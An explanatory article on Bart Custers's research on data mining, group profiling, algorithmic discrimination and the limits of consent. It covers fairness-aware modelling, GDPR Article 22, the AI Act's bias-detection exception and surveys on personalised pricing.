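# Bart Custers on data mining, profiling and algorithmic discrimination

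## Group profiling and its risks: the work up to 2004

Bart Custers is Professor of Law and Data Science at Leiden University in the Netherlands and head of eLaw, the university's Center for Law and Digital Technologies. He studied applied physics and law, and completed his doctoral dissertation, *The Power of Knowledge*, in 2004. He then worked as a management consultant, advised successive Dutch ministers of justice and, until 2016, led the department for crime, law enforcement and sanctions at WODC, the justice ministry's research centre. He has held the Leiden chair since 1 July 2019, according to Leiden University's *Bart Custers appointed as the new chair Law and Data Science*.

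Much of Custers's work concerns how insurers, banks, police forces and advertisers look for patterns in large databases and then treat people according to the patterns they fit. A lender may find that people in one postcode area repay less often than average, and then charge an applicant from that area more, whatever the applicant's own record. Custers began writing about this around 2000. He asked when such treatment is unfair, and whether laws that protect data about individuals have any effect on judgements about groups.

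### From data to decisions

Data mining is the automated analysis of large datasets to find new patterns and relations. A statistician usually starts with a hypothesis and tests it on a sample. Data-mining software can generate the hypotheses itself and test them on millions of records, many of which somebody gathered for another purpose. Custers describes the process most fully in *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society* (2013), the opening chapter of a book he co-edited on discrimination and privacy. It has five steps:

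1. Collection. An organisation asks people for data or reuses a database that already exists. Customers often have to fill in a form to get the product at all, and the form often asks for more than the purpose needs, in case the extra data prove useful later.
2. Preparation. Analysts order and group the data. Postcodes become regions, ages become five-year bands, and several forms of cancer become one disease group.
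3. Mining. Algorithms search for patterns. Clustering forms groups of similar records, classification assigns records to classes that the analyst fixed beforehand, and regression describes the data with a mathematical function.
4. Interpretation. People turn the statistical output into something they can understand, such as a graph, and pick out what is useful to them.
5. Action. Somebody selects customers, predicts patients' health risks or refuses an application.

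Analysts can return to an earlier step whenever the results do not answer their question. They also use judgement throughout, because Custers counts a pattern as knowledge only when a particular user finds it interesting and certain enough. A link between eating vegetables and good health may interest an insurer but not an employment agency. Certainty depends on sample size and data quality, which can be poor for mundane reasons. For example, databases that do not accept blank fields contain too many people born on 1 January, because 1-1 is the easiest date to type.

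### Judging people by their group

A profile is a property or set of properties ascribed to a person or group. Custers' example of a personal profile describes a Mr John Doe, who is 44 and married with two children, earns €25,000 a year, has no criminal record and went to hospital last year with lung cancer. A group profile describes a category of people, for example that smokers die a few years earlier on average, or that residents of postcode area 8391 have a higher risk of asthma. The characteristics in a group profile need not be causally related. Custers uses the hypothetical finding that drivers of red cars get colon cancer more often than drivers of blue ones.

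Many group profiles contain non-distributive properties, which are true of the group as a whole but not of every member. Schermer (2013), in *Risks of Profiling and the Limits of Data Protection Law*, gives the example of a neighbourhood whose residents are 20% more likely than average to default on a loan. This is true of the neighbourhood and of a resident picked at random, but not necessarily of John, Mary and William, who live there. Suppose that 5 in 100 borrowers default on average, so that 6 in 100 do so in this neighbourhood. A lender who refuses all the residents turns away 94 people who would have repaid for every 6 who would not, even though the neighbourhood has only one more defaulter per 100 borrowers than average.

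Custers took the idea of non-distributive properties from the ethicist Anton Vedder. In his article *KDD* (1999), short for "knowledge discovery in databases", Vedder called the tendency to judge people by their group's characteristics rather than their own merits "deindividualization". He thought privacy law defined personal data too narrowly to address this tendency, and proposed "categorical privacy" as a starting point for a remedy. He also suggested looking beyond privacy for principles for assessing the new technology.

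Custers separates the reliability of a profile from the reliability of its use, because an accurate profile can still lead to errors when it is used. If 240 motels in a sample of 300 are next to highways, it is fairly certain that 80% of all motels are, though this finding becomes less reliable as motels open and close. Even if it is exactly right that 80% of a neighbourhood's 1,000 residents are unemployed, a local government that writes to every resident about unemployment benefits will send 200 letters to people with jobs.

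Those 200 are false positives, people the profile wrongly includes. Unemployed people who live elsewhere and get no letter are false negatives. A misdirected letter does little harm, but an error rate of one in five would be more serious if inspectors used the same list to look for fraud. In *Profiling and Predictions* (2021), Custers argues that the acceptable level of accuracy depends on the use. An advertiser gains from an improvement of a few per cent, while a false match with a terrorist profile can keep a traveller off a plane. He adds that using a profile successfully can make it less useful. If border police learn that drug traffickers wear white tennis socks under their suits, they will arrest the traffickers who do, and the socks will soon stop being a useful sign. Custers would therefore like profiles to have expiry dates.

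In a 2003 conference paper, Custers argued that better statistics would solve only part of the problem, because even a perfectly reliable group profile can lead to unjustifiable treatment. An employer might know, for example, without any error, that every member of a certain family carries a gene for a disease that strikes in middle age. Refusing to hire them would involve no mistake of fact, so if it is wrong, it is because an employer should not use that information for that purpose. Custers concluded that society needed new ethical, legal and technological standards that recognise the harm particular types of information can do. More data about John, Mary and William might answer Vedder's complaint that the lender ignores their individual merits, but more data would not help the family with the gene, because the employer's information about them is already correct.

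### The case for profiling

Custers thinks an information society could hardly manage its data without profiles, and he has never argued for abandoning them. He grants that a decision-maker who relies on many recorded examples may avoid some human prejudice. Group profiles can also work better than personal ones. When a manufacturer discovers poison in its baby food, tracing every buyer takes too long, and a news item or an advertisement in magazines for parents reaches more of them. A woman who never travels looks like a poor prospect for a travel guide, but she may want one to keep up with her neighbours' conversation if they travel a lot. Profiling can also benefit the people profiled, as when doctors find members of a group at high risk of lung cancer early enough to treat them.

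The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer went further in *Profiles, Probabilities and Stereotypes* (2003), which Custers recommends as further reading in *Data Mining and Profiling in Big Data* (2018). Schauer defended judging by generalisations as such. A rule that makes airline pilots retire at sixty affects many who still see perfectly well, but it may still be a good rule if age predicts failing faculties and a mistake could do serious harm. He argued that individual assessment doesn't avoid generalisations either. An eyesight test, for example, is useful only because people with certain scores tend to fly worse.

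This is a strong reply to Vedder. John belongs to a neighbourhood, an age group and an occupation, each with its own default rate, and learning more about him mostly means placing him in a narrower group. The reply is much weaker against the argument Custers made in the same year. Schauer also held that a statistically sound generalisation must sometimes give way to justice, with race as the hardest case. Custers and Schauer differ mainly in emphasis, and both leave open which traits and which uses should be prohibited.

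### Proxies, and what data mining adds

Even when a society puts some traits off limits, a decision-maker can often reach the same people through a proxy, a seemingly neutral trait that stands in for the sensitive one. The classic case is redlining, in which American businesses marked neighbourhoods on a map with a red line and denied them products and services, to the detriment of black residents of the inner cities. Custers uses the word "masking" for any selection on a proxy in place of the sensitive trait, though some of his texts reserve it for deliberate cases.

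His own example is an insurer that finds high health risks in one postcode area. Rejecting applicants because of their health may be unlawful, but rejecting them because of their postcode may be acceptable, since companies are generally free to choose where they do business. The applicants do not know what their address reveals about them. Deleting the sensitive traits from the database does not prevent such indirect discrimination, as Custers and his colleagues found when they tried it a few years later.

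Redlining needs only a map and a pen, but Custers gives four reasons, of unequal weight, for treating data mining separately. One is scale, since software can test thousands of hypotheses, while testing twice as many by hand takes twice as many researchers. Custers concedes that this makes known problems worse without necessarily creating new ones, but it does weaken claims of certainty. At the usual confidence level of 95%, a thousand tests of relations that do not exist will yield about fifty patterns that look significant, unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests.

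Another reason is that data mining finds relations of every kind, whereas researchers who choose their own hypotheses usually look for causes. A correlation is often enough to act on. Doctors can screen people at risk of a disease before anyone understands why they are at risk, and an insurer can refuse to cover them on the same basis. The contrast with older methods may be overstated, but software can find proxies that nobody was looking for.

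The third reason, that mining can link trivial information to sensitive information, seems the most important for the law. If the finding about red cars were true, anyone who told a garage the colour of their car would unknowingly disclose something about their health. They might not even know that the at-risk group existed. Custers later returned to such predictions in his work on consent.

Finally, digital records persist because copies spread and nobody can trace and delete them all. In profiling, this means that people cannot take back a trivial fact when a later analysis makes it revealing.

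### *The Power of Knowledge*

The dissertation applied this analysis to medical data, where the good and bad uses of a profile are closely related. Epidemiologists use group profiles to find the causes of diseases, diagnose them, predict their course and choose treatments. An insurer, an employer or a bank can use the same findings to decide who gets a policy, a job or a loan. The knowledge can also do harm without any decision, by stigmatising a group or confronting people with a prognosis they did not want to hear.

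European data protection law offered limited help because it regulated the collection and processing of personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A statement about everyone who eats peanut butter does not identify anyone. Custers warned that, as a result, people were increasingly being judged as members of groups, such as residents of a postcode area, consumers of peanut butter or DNA carriers.

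Custers looked for remedies in data protection law, public health law and anti-discrimination law, and also in cryptography, which can restrict the coupling of data from different sources or make it harder to identify the people in a database. None of these is enough alone. Preventing the coupling of data keeps some harmful patterns from being found, but also some that epidemiologists need. Making records anonymous protects the patients in the database, but a profile drawn from those records applies just as well to an outsider who fits it. Anti-discrimination law deals with the decision itself, but it protects mainly people who share a trait listed in the law, and eating peanut butter is not a listed trait. He proposed combining ethics, law and technology so that each makes up for what the others lack.

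By 2013 Custers had come to put less trust in keeping data apart. He considered principles such as "select before you collect" difficult to enforce when databases are linked, and preferred controlling how organisations use data, through transparency and accountability.

### What the GDPR changed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It still protects only personal data, and it prohibits processing special categories of data, such as health, ethnicity and religion, unless an exception applies. Unlike the 1995 directive it replaced, the GDPR defines profiling. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, divides the definition into two requirements. The processing of personal data must be automated, and its aim must be to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, reliability or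 economic situation.

Article 22 gives people a right to be spared decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, for example on the basis of a profile, if such a decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. When the Dutch legislature explained the article, it reasoned, much as Custers did, that the negative traits of a group could count against an individual who does not have them. The Dutch implementing act therefore contains a general exception for automated decisions without profiling, such as traffic fines, but not for decisions based on profiles.

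For five years the article hardly mattered in Dutch practice. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Schufa, a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. Schufa argued, in effect, that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the banks refused almost everyone with a poor score. Otherwise applicants would have been left without an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and the bureau would not have had to.

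It is disputed how much further the ruling applies. In March 2024, the Dutch state's lawyers advised that selecting someone for an extra tax check based on a risk profile would probably also fall under Article 22. In October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority said that public bodies could make such selections without specific legislation if they met five conditions, including checks for discrimination and meaningful human involvement. Çapkurt finds that advice questionable.

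Whether group profiles still escape the law depends on whether they have been linked to a person. Schermer, who wrote before the GDPR, thought the gap was small, because a profile is useful only if the profiler can link it to somebody, and singling a person out, even through a cookie and without a name, makes the profile personal data. Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, agree that this link makes a profile personal data. Their example is the statement that 55% of all teenagers are gamers, which becomes personal data only once somebody ascribes it to John, who is a teenager.

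Before then, the GDPR barely applies to the statement. Spain's data protection authority makes the same point in *Group Privacy*. It says that the data behind a group profile may not count as personal data, even when they include sensitive information, and that groups an analyst puts together ad hoc have no legal status that would let them object. In the original form of redlining, a company decides not to open a branch in a poor neighbourhood, and it may never link its profile to any individual.

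John's rights are also weaker than they look once the profile has been applied to him. Custers and Vrabec conclude from the wording of the regulation that he can object to the profiling and invoke Article 22, and that he has a partial right to find out about the profile. They find that he cannot have the category or profile corrected or erased, so even if he contests the decision, the generalisation stays in place for other teenagers.

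In 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Data would count as personal only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person, which would have left more profiling data outside the GDPR. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft*, welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop both this change and a revision of Article 22. A note from the presidency of the Council of the EU for a meeting on 24 April said that most member states' delegations wanted to keep the existing definition. The text of 21 May kept it, and the reform was still before the Council on 11 June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

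## Discrimination by data mining: from deleting sensitive data to rethinking the law, 2009 to 2026

In October 2009 Custers began a project with the computer scientist Toon Calders and the legal scholars Bart Schermer and Tal Zarsky. They studied whether programmers could build legal and ethical rules into data-mining algorithms, so that the software would not produce discriminatory rules for selecting people. The Netherlands Organization for Scientific Research funded the project, and police and justice departments supplied data for the tests.

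The team found that even after they took the simplest remedy and deleted gender, ethnic background and nationality from the database, data mining still produced possibly discriminatory patterns. The project was due to end after a year, but the four continued working together because of this result and later edited a book, *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (2013).

The book discusses a German dataset on loan applicants in which credit ratings vary with age. Deleting the age column does not remove the difference, because other columns, such as home ownership, predict age quite well. Such a pattern is only "possibly" discriminatory because indirect discrimination also depends on whether the lender can justify the criterion, which the data alone cannot show.

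### Using the trait to correct the model

If a model can reconstruct a deleted trait, an analyst may do better to keep the trait and use it to correct the model. Calders tried this with Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy in the book's chapter *Techniques for discrimination-free predictive models* (2013). They imagined a bank that trains a model on its existing customers to find people with high incomes for a special offer. In their small example, four of five men have a high income but only two of five women. They defined discrimination as the difference between these shares, here 40 percentage points.

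One of their techniques, "massaging", changes a few labels in the training data. The analyst trains an ordinary model and uses it to rank the customers by how likely they are to have a high income. The analyst then gives the highest-ranked woman with a low-income label a high-income label, and gives the lowest-ranked man with a high-income label a low-income one. Three of five people in each group now have the high-income label, and the analyst trains the final model on the altered data. Other techniques change how the algorithm builds a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions, or relabel some end points of a finished tree.

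Kamiran and colleagues tested these techniques on the records of 48,842 people, in which the share of men with a high income was 19.45 points above the share of women. An ordinary decision tree that did not use sex to make predictions still produced a gap of 16.65 points and classified 86.01% of people correctly. Cleaning the training data and changing how the algorithm built the tree cut the gap to 3.32 points and lowered accuracy to 84.44%. Relabelling the tree's end points removed the gap, with accuracy that they describe as reasonably high.

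Narrowing the gap therefore led to about 16 more mistakes per 1,000 people, which seems acceptable for a bank's advertising. But these labels were people's real incomes, so a model that finds equal shares of high earners among men and women has to be wrong about some of them. Lower accuracy matters less when the labels record past decisions by prejudiced managers, because matching those decisions doesn't make a model better. The measure also treats the whole gap as discrimination, even if working hours or education explain part of it. Kamiran and colleagues set this aside, and the editors concede that none of the book's techniques can guarantee a model that would survive a court case.

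### Controlling use instead of access

In the last chapter, Custers and his fellow editors drew a broader conclusion. Privacy law and discrimination law had relied on much the same remedy, keeping data away from people who might misuse them, and the editors argued that it was failing. People seldom know who holds their data, since organisations buy, share and link databases. An organisation that lacks a fact about someone can often predict it. Anonymity does not help either, as Custers had argued in his dissertation. A company also cannot specify in advance how it will use data if it does not yet know what the mining will find, and many companies state only vague purposes such as "to better understand your needs".

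The editors therefore wanted the law to focus on what organisations do with data. Organisations would have to be open about their methods and answer for the results, under concepts from liability law such as redress. Auditors could use data mining to search an organisation's own decisions for discrimination. The editors compared fighting discrimination to fighting spam, because a ban on spam has little effect without filters that detect it, and each better filter prompts new ways around it.

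The case is strong for discrimination, where the team had seen deleting sensitive data fail. It is weaker for privacy, because some of the harm comes from collection itself. The theft of a medical file harms the patient even if the hospital used the file responsibly, and a limit on access can be worth having even if it is imperfect. Accountability after the fact also requires someone to notice the harm. The editors worried that data mining would create disadvantaged groups whose members are scattered through society, have no common political voice and may not know what is happening to them.

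Another difficulty is that auditors need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a neutral criterion stands in for it. The editors acknowledged that gathering such data would create its own privacy problems.

### Why a fair model may need to know ethnicity

Custers returned to this conflict in 2016 with the computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė. They argued that the regulatory aim of preventing discrimination by algorithms contradicts the aim of collecting as little personal data as possible. Using standard regression models, they showed that an analyst may need the sensitive trait to build a model, although the finished model does not need it to make decisions.

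Suppose a company has always paid its workers 1,000 a month, plus 100 for each year of study and minus 500 if they belong to a minority. It now wants a formula for setting pay and fits one to the records of four workers. The last two columns show what they would earn under two different formulas.

| Worker | Years of study | Past pay | Formula fitted without ethnicity | Formula fitted with ethnicity, then averaged |
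|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, A | 3 | 1,300 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Majority, B | 5 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Minority, C | 1 | 600 | 600 | 850 |
| Minority, D | 3 | 800 | 1,050 | 1,050 |

If the analyst leaves ethnicity out, the best-fitting line is 375 + 225 × years of study. A year of study seems to be worth 225, although the company paid only 100 for it. Minority workers in these data have studied less, so years of study partly indicate ethnicity, and the estimate for years of study includes some of the old deduction of 500 for minority workers. Each extra year of study goes with a fall of 0.25 in the share of minority workers, and −500 × −0.25 gives the additional 125. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The bias disappears only if the company never made the deduction or if study and ethnicity are uncorrelated.

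If the analyst includes ethnicity, the regression recovers the true rule, which adds 100 per year of study and separately deducts 500. The analyst then replaces the deduction with its average over all four workers, 250, to get 750 + 100 × years. This formula does not require anyone's ethnicity. The gap between the groups' average pay falls from 450 to 200, and the remaining gap is due entirely to the majority's two additional years of study.

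Both formulas cost the company the same in total and pay A and D equally. The formula fitted without ethnicity therefore looks fair to anyone who compares workers with the same education. But it harms C, who gets 250 less than under the other formula.

The result depends on treating the difference in study as fair. If C left school early because the good schools turned minority children away, the better formula still passes that injustice on. The measure in the income chapter would count every difference between the groups as discrimination, including the remaining 200, and statistics can't be used to decide which of these two standards is right.

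The method is also easiest to trust in the setting where Žliobaitė and Custers demonstrated it, a standard regression, because ethnicity has its own term that the analyst can find and replace. A more complicated model may combine ethnicity with dozens of other variables and have no such term. Even in a regression, the estimated effect of ethnicity depends on which other variables are included. If the company had also rewarded experience and the analyst had no data on it, the estimated deduction could reflect differences in experience as well as discrimination.

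Finally, somebody has to collect data on the ethnicity of the workers whose records the company uses to build the formula. The company does not need this data for people who apply later, which limits the intrusion but does not remove it.

### An exception for detecting bias

In Europe that collection is often illegal, because ethnicity is among the GDPR's special categories of data. In *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, the lawyers van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the exceptions to the ban on processing such data seldom cover testing for bias. An employer could ask job applicants for consent, but applicants may feel they have to agree, and consent not freely given is usually invalid. A specific EU or national law could permit the testing, but the two lawyers found none in force when they wrote. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can check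 for a pay gap between men and women more easily than for one between ethnic groups.

The two lawyers kept changing their minds about whether the GDPR needed a new exception. An exception would let organisations test their systems for bias and might make consumers trust them more. But people may feel uneasy if an employer records their religion or sexual preference, and stored data can leak. Some firms might also collect sensitive data for other purposes and claim to be checking for bias. Even with the data, a firm might not be able to correct its system, because the techniques were still immature. The lawyers left the choice to politicians and suggested safeguards such as testing under the supervision of a data protection authority. Van Bekkum (2023) added in a presentation that no safeguard is perfect. For example, artificial records protect privacy better when they resemble the real ones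 less, but this also makes them less useful.

An exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, such as developers of software that selects job applicants, to process special categories of data as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to apply appropriate safeguards. When the exception was still a proposal, van Bekkum asked who would decide what was "appropriate".

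The exception has since moved to a new article and become broader. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and inserted Article 4a, on bias detection, into the AI Act. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended Act, the clause on the Act's relation to the GDPR now refers to Article 4a instead of Article 10(5). The opening of the new article, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, keeps the test of strict necessity for providers of high-risk systems.

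The larger change is that organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of all other AI systems and models, may now process sensitive data for this purpose too, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. They may do so only when strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary, but the Parliament and the Council restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In July, the separate omnibus that would amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

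European law now reflects the core of Žliobaitė and Custers's argument, ten years after they made it, and applies it to far more than regression models. But a company that is allowed to test must still choose which result to aim for. The employer in the invented example could now have a legal basis for measuring the gap between its ethnic groups, but would have to decide for itself whether 200 is acceptable.

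### Which traits should the law protect?

Testing for bias also requires a list of traits. Since his earliest work, Custers had worried about profiles that disadvantage people for a trait no law mentions. Computer scientists had meanwhile written a great deal about making algorithms fairer, and he now asked whether the lists of traits in discrimination law needed to change.

Custers used online pricing to illustrate two different problems. The American tutoring company Princeton Review charged different prices in different places, and customers with an Asian background were almost twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price. Location served as a proxy for ethnicity, so the existing ban on indirect discrimination could apply, provided someone noticed the pattern. His second example was a taxi app that charges more when the customer's phone battery is low. Many people would consider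 this unfair, but a low battery is not a protected ground and need not be a proxy for one.

Custers (2023), in *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy*, compared English translations of the constitutions of all 27 EU member states. He sorted the grounds listed in their equal treatment provisions into 15 categories. Thirteen constitutions have a closed list, which protects only the grounds it names. The other 14 are open, usually because the list ends with a phrase such as "or other status". Three of these, those of Ireland, Latvia and Luxembourg, guarantee equal treatment without naming any ground.

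The constitutions list seven grounds on average. Bulgaria and Slovakia have the most, with 12 each, while Belgium and Denmark have only two each. Religion, gender and race appear most often, and sexual orientation, age and health least often. Custers found that about half of the countries protect wealth and social status; an article he co-wrote a year later gives the number as 11. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists 15 grounds, more than any of the constitutions, and is the only one of these texts to mention genetic features.

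Custers takes the variety as a strong sign that Europeans disagree about which grounds deserve protection. He partly accepts that it could also reflect the age of the constitutions, since they are slow to change. The Dutch constitution added disability and sexual orientation only in 2023, and the Charter did not take full effect until 2009. The counts also depend on drafting. Slovakia's 12 grounds, for example, include both race and skin colour, which Custers put in one category but counted as two grounds.

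A more serious limit is that he left out ordinary legislation and case law, because they are scattered, hard to access and written in many languages. Denmark's constitution lists two grounds, but EU directives also require the country to prohibit discrimination at work on grounds such as disability, age and sexual orientation. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how well the law protects a Danish job applicant. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that there is no European consensus on what to do about grounds nobody has listed yet.

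Custers prefers open lists for those grounds because algorithms circumvent closed ones too easily and legislators cannot foresee which trait will matter next. With an open list, a court does not have to establish that a low battery is a proxy for a listed trait. He also wants courts to pay more attention to whether a decision is unfair and how vulnerable the affected people are, meaning how far their economic, social or institutional position already restricts their opportunities. He borrows this emphasis from the legal scholars Martha Fineman and Tetyana Krupiy. A phrase like "or other status" would then cover any trait whose use causes harm or unfairness similar to that caused by using the listed ones. Custers would keep the lists as examples, whereas the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove wants to remove the similar list of sensitive data from data protection law.

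Custers himself raises the main objection to open standards, which is that they make the law less certain. A company with a closed list knows that it may not price by religion, but under a general duty to be fair, it may not learn whether it can price by battery level until somebody sues. He replies that courts already apply standards of fairness in consumer law and of harm in liability law, and work out their meaning case by case. He could have added that closed lists offer less certainty than they seem to, because a company that uses hundreds of neutral variables cannot easily know which of them are proxies, and it can be liable for indirect discrimination without intending any. Still, courts can clarify a standard only if people sue, and customers rarely discover why they paid a particular price.

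### What consumers consider unfair

Knowing what people regard as unfair can help courts judge fairness. In *Discrimination grounds and personalised pricing*, Heidary, van der Rest and Custers (2024) asked 727 Dutch adults about 25 grounds on which an online shop might vary its prices, some prohibited by law and some not. They divided the grounds into five sets of five and randomly assigned each participant one set. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether using each ground was fair, whether it matched their own norms and society's, whether the law should prohibit it, and whether it would reduce their trust in the market.

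No ground reached the midpoint of 4 for fairness. Loyalty status came closest at 3.82, followed by location at 3.57, and religion came last at 2.27. On average, participants rated the prohibited grounds 0.43 points less fair than the permitted ones, so the law broadly matches opinion. Intelligence and physical appearance were the clearest exceptions. Support for prohibiting prices based on them was 5.39 and 5.35 respectively, slightly above the 5.30 for race or ethnicity. Battery level scored 2.79 for fairness, about the same as disability at 2.83. Income or wealth had one of the higher fairness scores, 3.45, although many constitutions protect it.

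These scores are more reliable for ranking the grounds than for measuring how much people object to each. Participants disliked personalised pricing in general, giving it 2.47 out of 7, and that dislike probably lowered every score. The question left out whether the customer would pay more or less, which matters a lot for a ground like wealth or student status. Only about 145 people judged each ground. The researchers wanted the sample to represent Dutch adults who use the internet, but 63% of the participants were women and their average age was under 35.

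Heidary and colleagues considered it worth discussing whether legislators should add intelligence and appearance to the lists, but warned that ever longer lists could weaken protection. They preferred to look at how a company uses data in a particular case and what harm results. Courts could then use the open lists to prohibit new grounds where necessary. EU consumer law gives customers little help in bringing such cases. A shop must tell them that it has personalised a price automatically, but not which of their characteristics it used.

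## The limits of consent, 2012 to 2026

A customer who dislikes personalised prices might try to avoid them by refusing to let the shop use their data. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. Five apply only when the processing is necessary, for example because a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. Custers, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out in *The role of consent in an algorithmic society* (2022) that consent is the only ground without this requirement.

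Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must actively agree, for example by ticking a box, and a pre-ticked box does not count. They can withdraw their consent at any time, and the organisation must be able to prove that they gave it.

These rules rest on informational self-determination, the idea that people should decide for themselves when, how and to what extent information about them is used. The American scholar Alan Westin developed it in the 1960s, and Germany's Constitutional Court first used the term in 1983. The idea resembles older privacy rights, under which a visitor who enters a house with the owner's permission does not violate the owner's privacy. But it assumes that people know what they are agreeing to, weigh the risks and can refuse. From 2012, Custers questioned each assumption.

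### Predicting what people withhold

People often have good reasons to withhold information. They may want to tell their doctor about an illness but not their car insurer. Custers (2012), in *Predicting Data that People Refuse to Disclose*, argued that data mining makes such a refusal much less effective, because it can predict the missing information.

Suppose a life insurer asks applicants whether they smoke, and 1,000 do not answer. The insurer finds from earlier customers' answers that postcode and shopping habits predict smoking fairly well. It applies this pattern to these 1,000 applicants and marks 200 of them as smokers. This creates personal data that the applicants chose not to supply. They can hardly object to a prediction they have never heard of, and the insurer can set their premiums as if they had answered.

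The prediction may also be wrong. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 do smoke, but the insurer has identified only 150 of them and wrongly marked 50 non-smokers as smokers. Those 50 will pay a smoker's premium unless they answer the question after all. People thus disclose what they wanted to keep private so that the organisation will judge them correctly. Custers calls this a privacy paradox, and he had already noted it in his dissertation.

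The pressure to disclose is uneven, because the 50 smokers whom the insurer missed have good reason to stay silent. If the 50 non-smokers on the insurer's list speak up, only smokers remain on it, so the insurer's guesses about them become more reliable.

The paradox affects only applicants who know or suspect that the insurer is guessing, and Custers stresses that such predictions are hard to discover. It also depends on the insurer believing applicants who disclose information. Refusing still has some value when a prediction is too weak to be worth acting on.

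The loss of control is harder to answer. The insurer learned the pattern from customers who replied, so their decision affected people who chose not to. Custers and colleagues later listed consent's focus on the individual among its failures. They mention group consent as a possible replacement, perhaps by majority vote, but a majority could then overrule people who wanted to refuse.

### Policies that few people read

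Even where refusing still has an effect, people may not know what they are accepting. In *Privacy Expectations of Social Media Users* (2014), Custers and his Leiden colleagues Simone van der Hof and Bart Schermer compared the privacy policies of eight websites, including Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia, with users' expectations. They checked the policies against 17 criteria for informed consent, such as whether a policy covered children's consent, the purposes of data processing and users' rights. To find out what users expected, they relied mainly on a 2011 online survey with 75 questions and subquestions, which 8,621 people from 26 countries completed at least in part.

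The researchers recorded only whether a policy addressed a subject, so a website that admitted to having no security measures would have passed on security. The policies did well on this easy test. All eight covered which data the site collected and why, and four covered all or almost all of the criteria. The main gap was users' rights, which only four covered.

About three quarters of respondents said that they never, rarely or only sometimes read a website's privacy policy when they opened an account. Of those who never read policies, 56% said the policies were too long and only 7% said they did not care. Facebook's policy had 9,500 words, which the researchers estimated would take more than an hour to read. Among people who had read policies, 64% said they understood all or most of what they read, though the survey did not test their understanding.

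Many respondents acted on concerns about privacy. Some 82% changed their privacy settings at least sometimes, and 47% had at some point avoided or left a website because they disliked its policy. They knew more about some uses of their data than others. For example, 79% knew that a website could use their profile to choose the advertisements they saw, but only 54% knew that it could sell information about their behaviour, without their name, to other companies.

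The respondents were 30 years old on average and 45% were students, partly because many of the organisations that distributed the survey were universities. The survey also had no question about how important each of the 17 criteria was. Custers and colleagues inferred this from other answers and from earlier research, so their comparison of policies and expectations is only rough.

There is better evidence that few people read policies, although a 2011 Eurobarometer survey found that 58% of European internet users read them. Both surveys relied on self-reports. In an experiment cited in the 2022 chapter, participants spent no more than 90 seconds on average on a policy that takes 10 to 15 minutes to read. A company can therefore give customers all the information the law requires and still leave most of them uninformed.

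### How stricter rules could weaken consent

In 2012 the European Commission proposed that consent should always be explicit. In *The crisis of consent* (2014), Schermer, Custers and van der Hof argued that this would make consent even less effective. They thought the legal requirements were already causing "consent desensitisation", in which people face so many requests that they stop considering them. Their anecdotal example is the games retailer Gamestation, which asked customers to sign over their immortal souls in its terms and conditions; 88% agreed.

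The argument is plausible, because a request is partly a warning, and people stop noticing warnings that appear everywhere. But low reading rates do not prove it, since people might ignore consent requests however few they received. Stricter rules can also protect inattentive people. If only a deliberate click counts as consent, someone who overlooks a pre-ticked box has not agreed. Websites can undo this protection by blocking the page until the visitor clicks something and making "accept" the easiest choice.

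The final GDPR took a middle course. Consent always requires a clear statement or action, but it must be explicit only in some cases, such as for special categories of data.

Schermer and colleagues looked for an alternative in the "fair transaction" model of the ethicists Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer. In this model, the validity of consent depends less on whether people have fully understood their choice and more on whether the other party has treated them fairly. In one example, a person allows a company to use their data for a credit check and later pays a higher price because the company reuses the data for pricing. That seems unfair even if a clause in the privacy policy permitted it. Like the accountability that Custers and his fellow editors had proposed in 2013, this model still depends on someone noticing what the company did.

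### An expiry date for consent

Organisations seldom ask for consent again once they have it. Custers, van der Hof and colleagues (2013), in *Informed Consent in Social Media Use*, noted that most social media sites left users to check for changes to the privacy policy, which they did not do. They suggested that consent should lapse unless the user renewed it within, say, two or three years. Custers returned to the idea in a 2016 article, arguing that consenting once often means consenting forever, even though methods of analysing data change quickly.

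Suppose a woman joins a dating site in January 2026 and her consent is valid for two years. Before January 2028, the site has to ask her again and explain what it now does with her data. If she agrees, a new period starts. If she refuses or ignores the message, the site must stop using her data unless it has another legal ground. Without an expiry date, she could still withdraw her consent, but she would have to remember the account and take the initiative.

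Expiry dates would therefore help most with forgotten accounts and with uses of data that have changed since registration. They would not make policies shorter, give people a real choice about a website that all their friends use, or stop a company from predicting what somebody has withheld.

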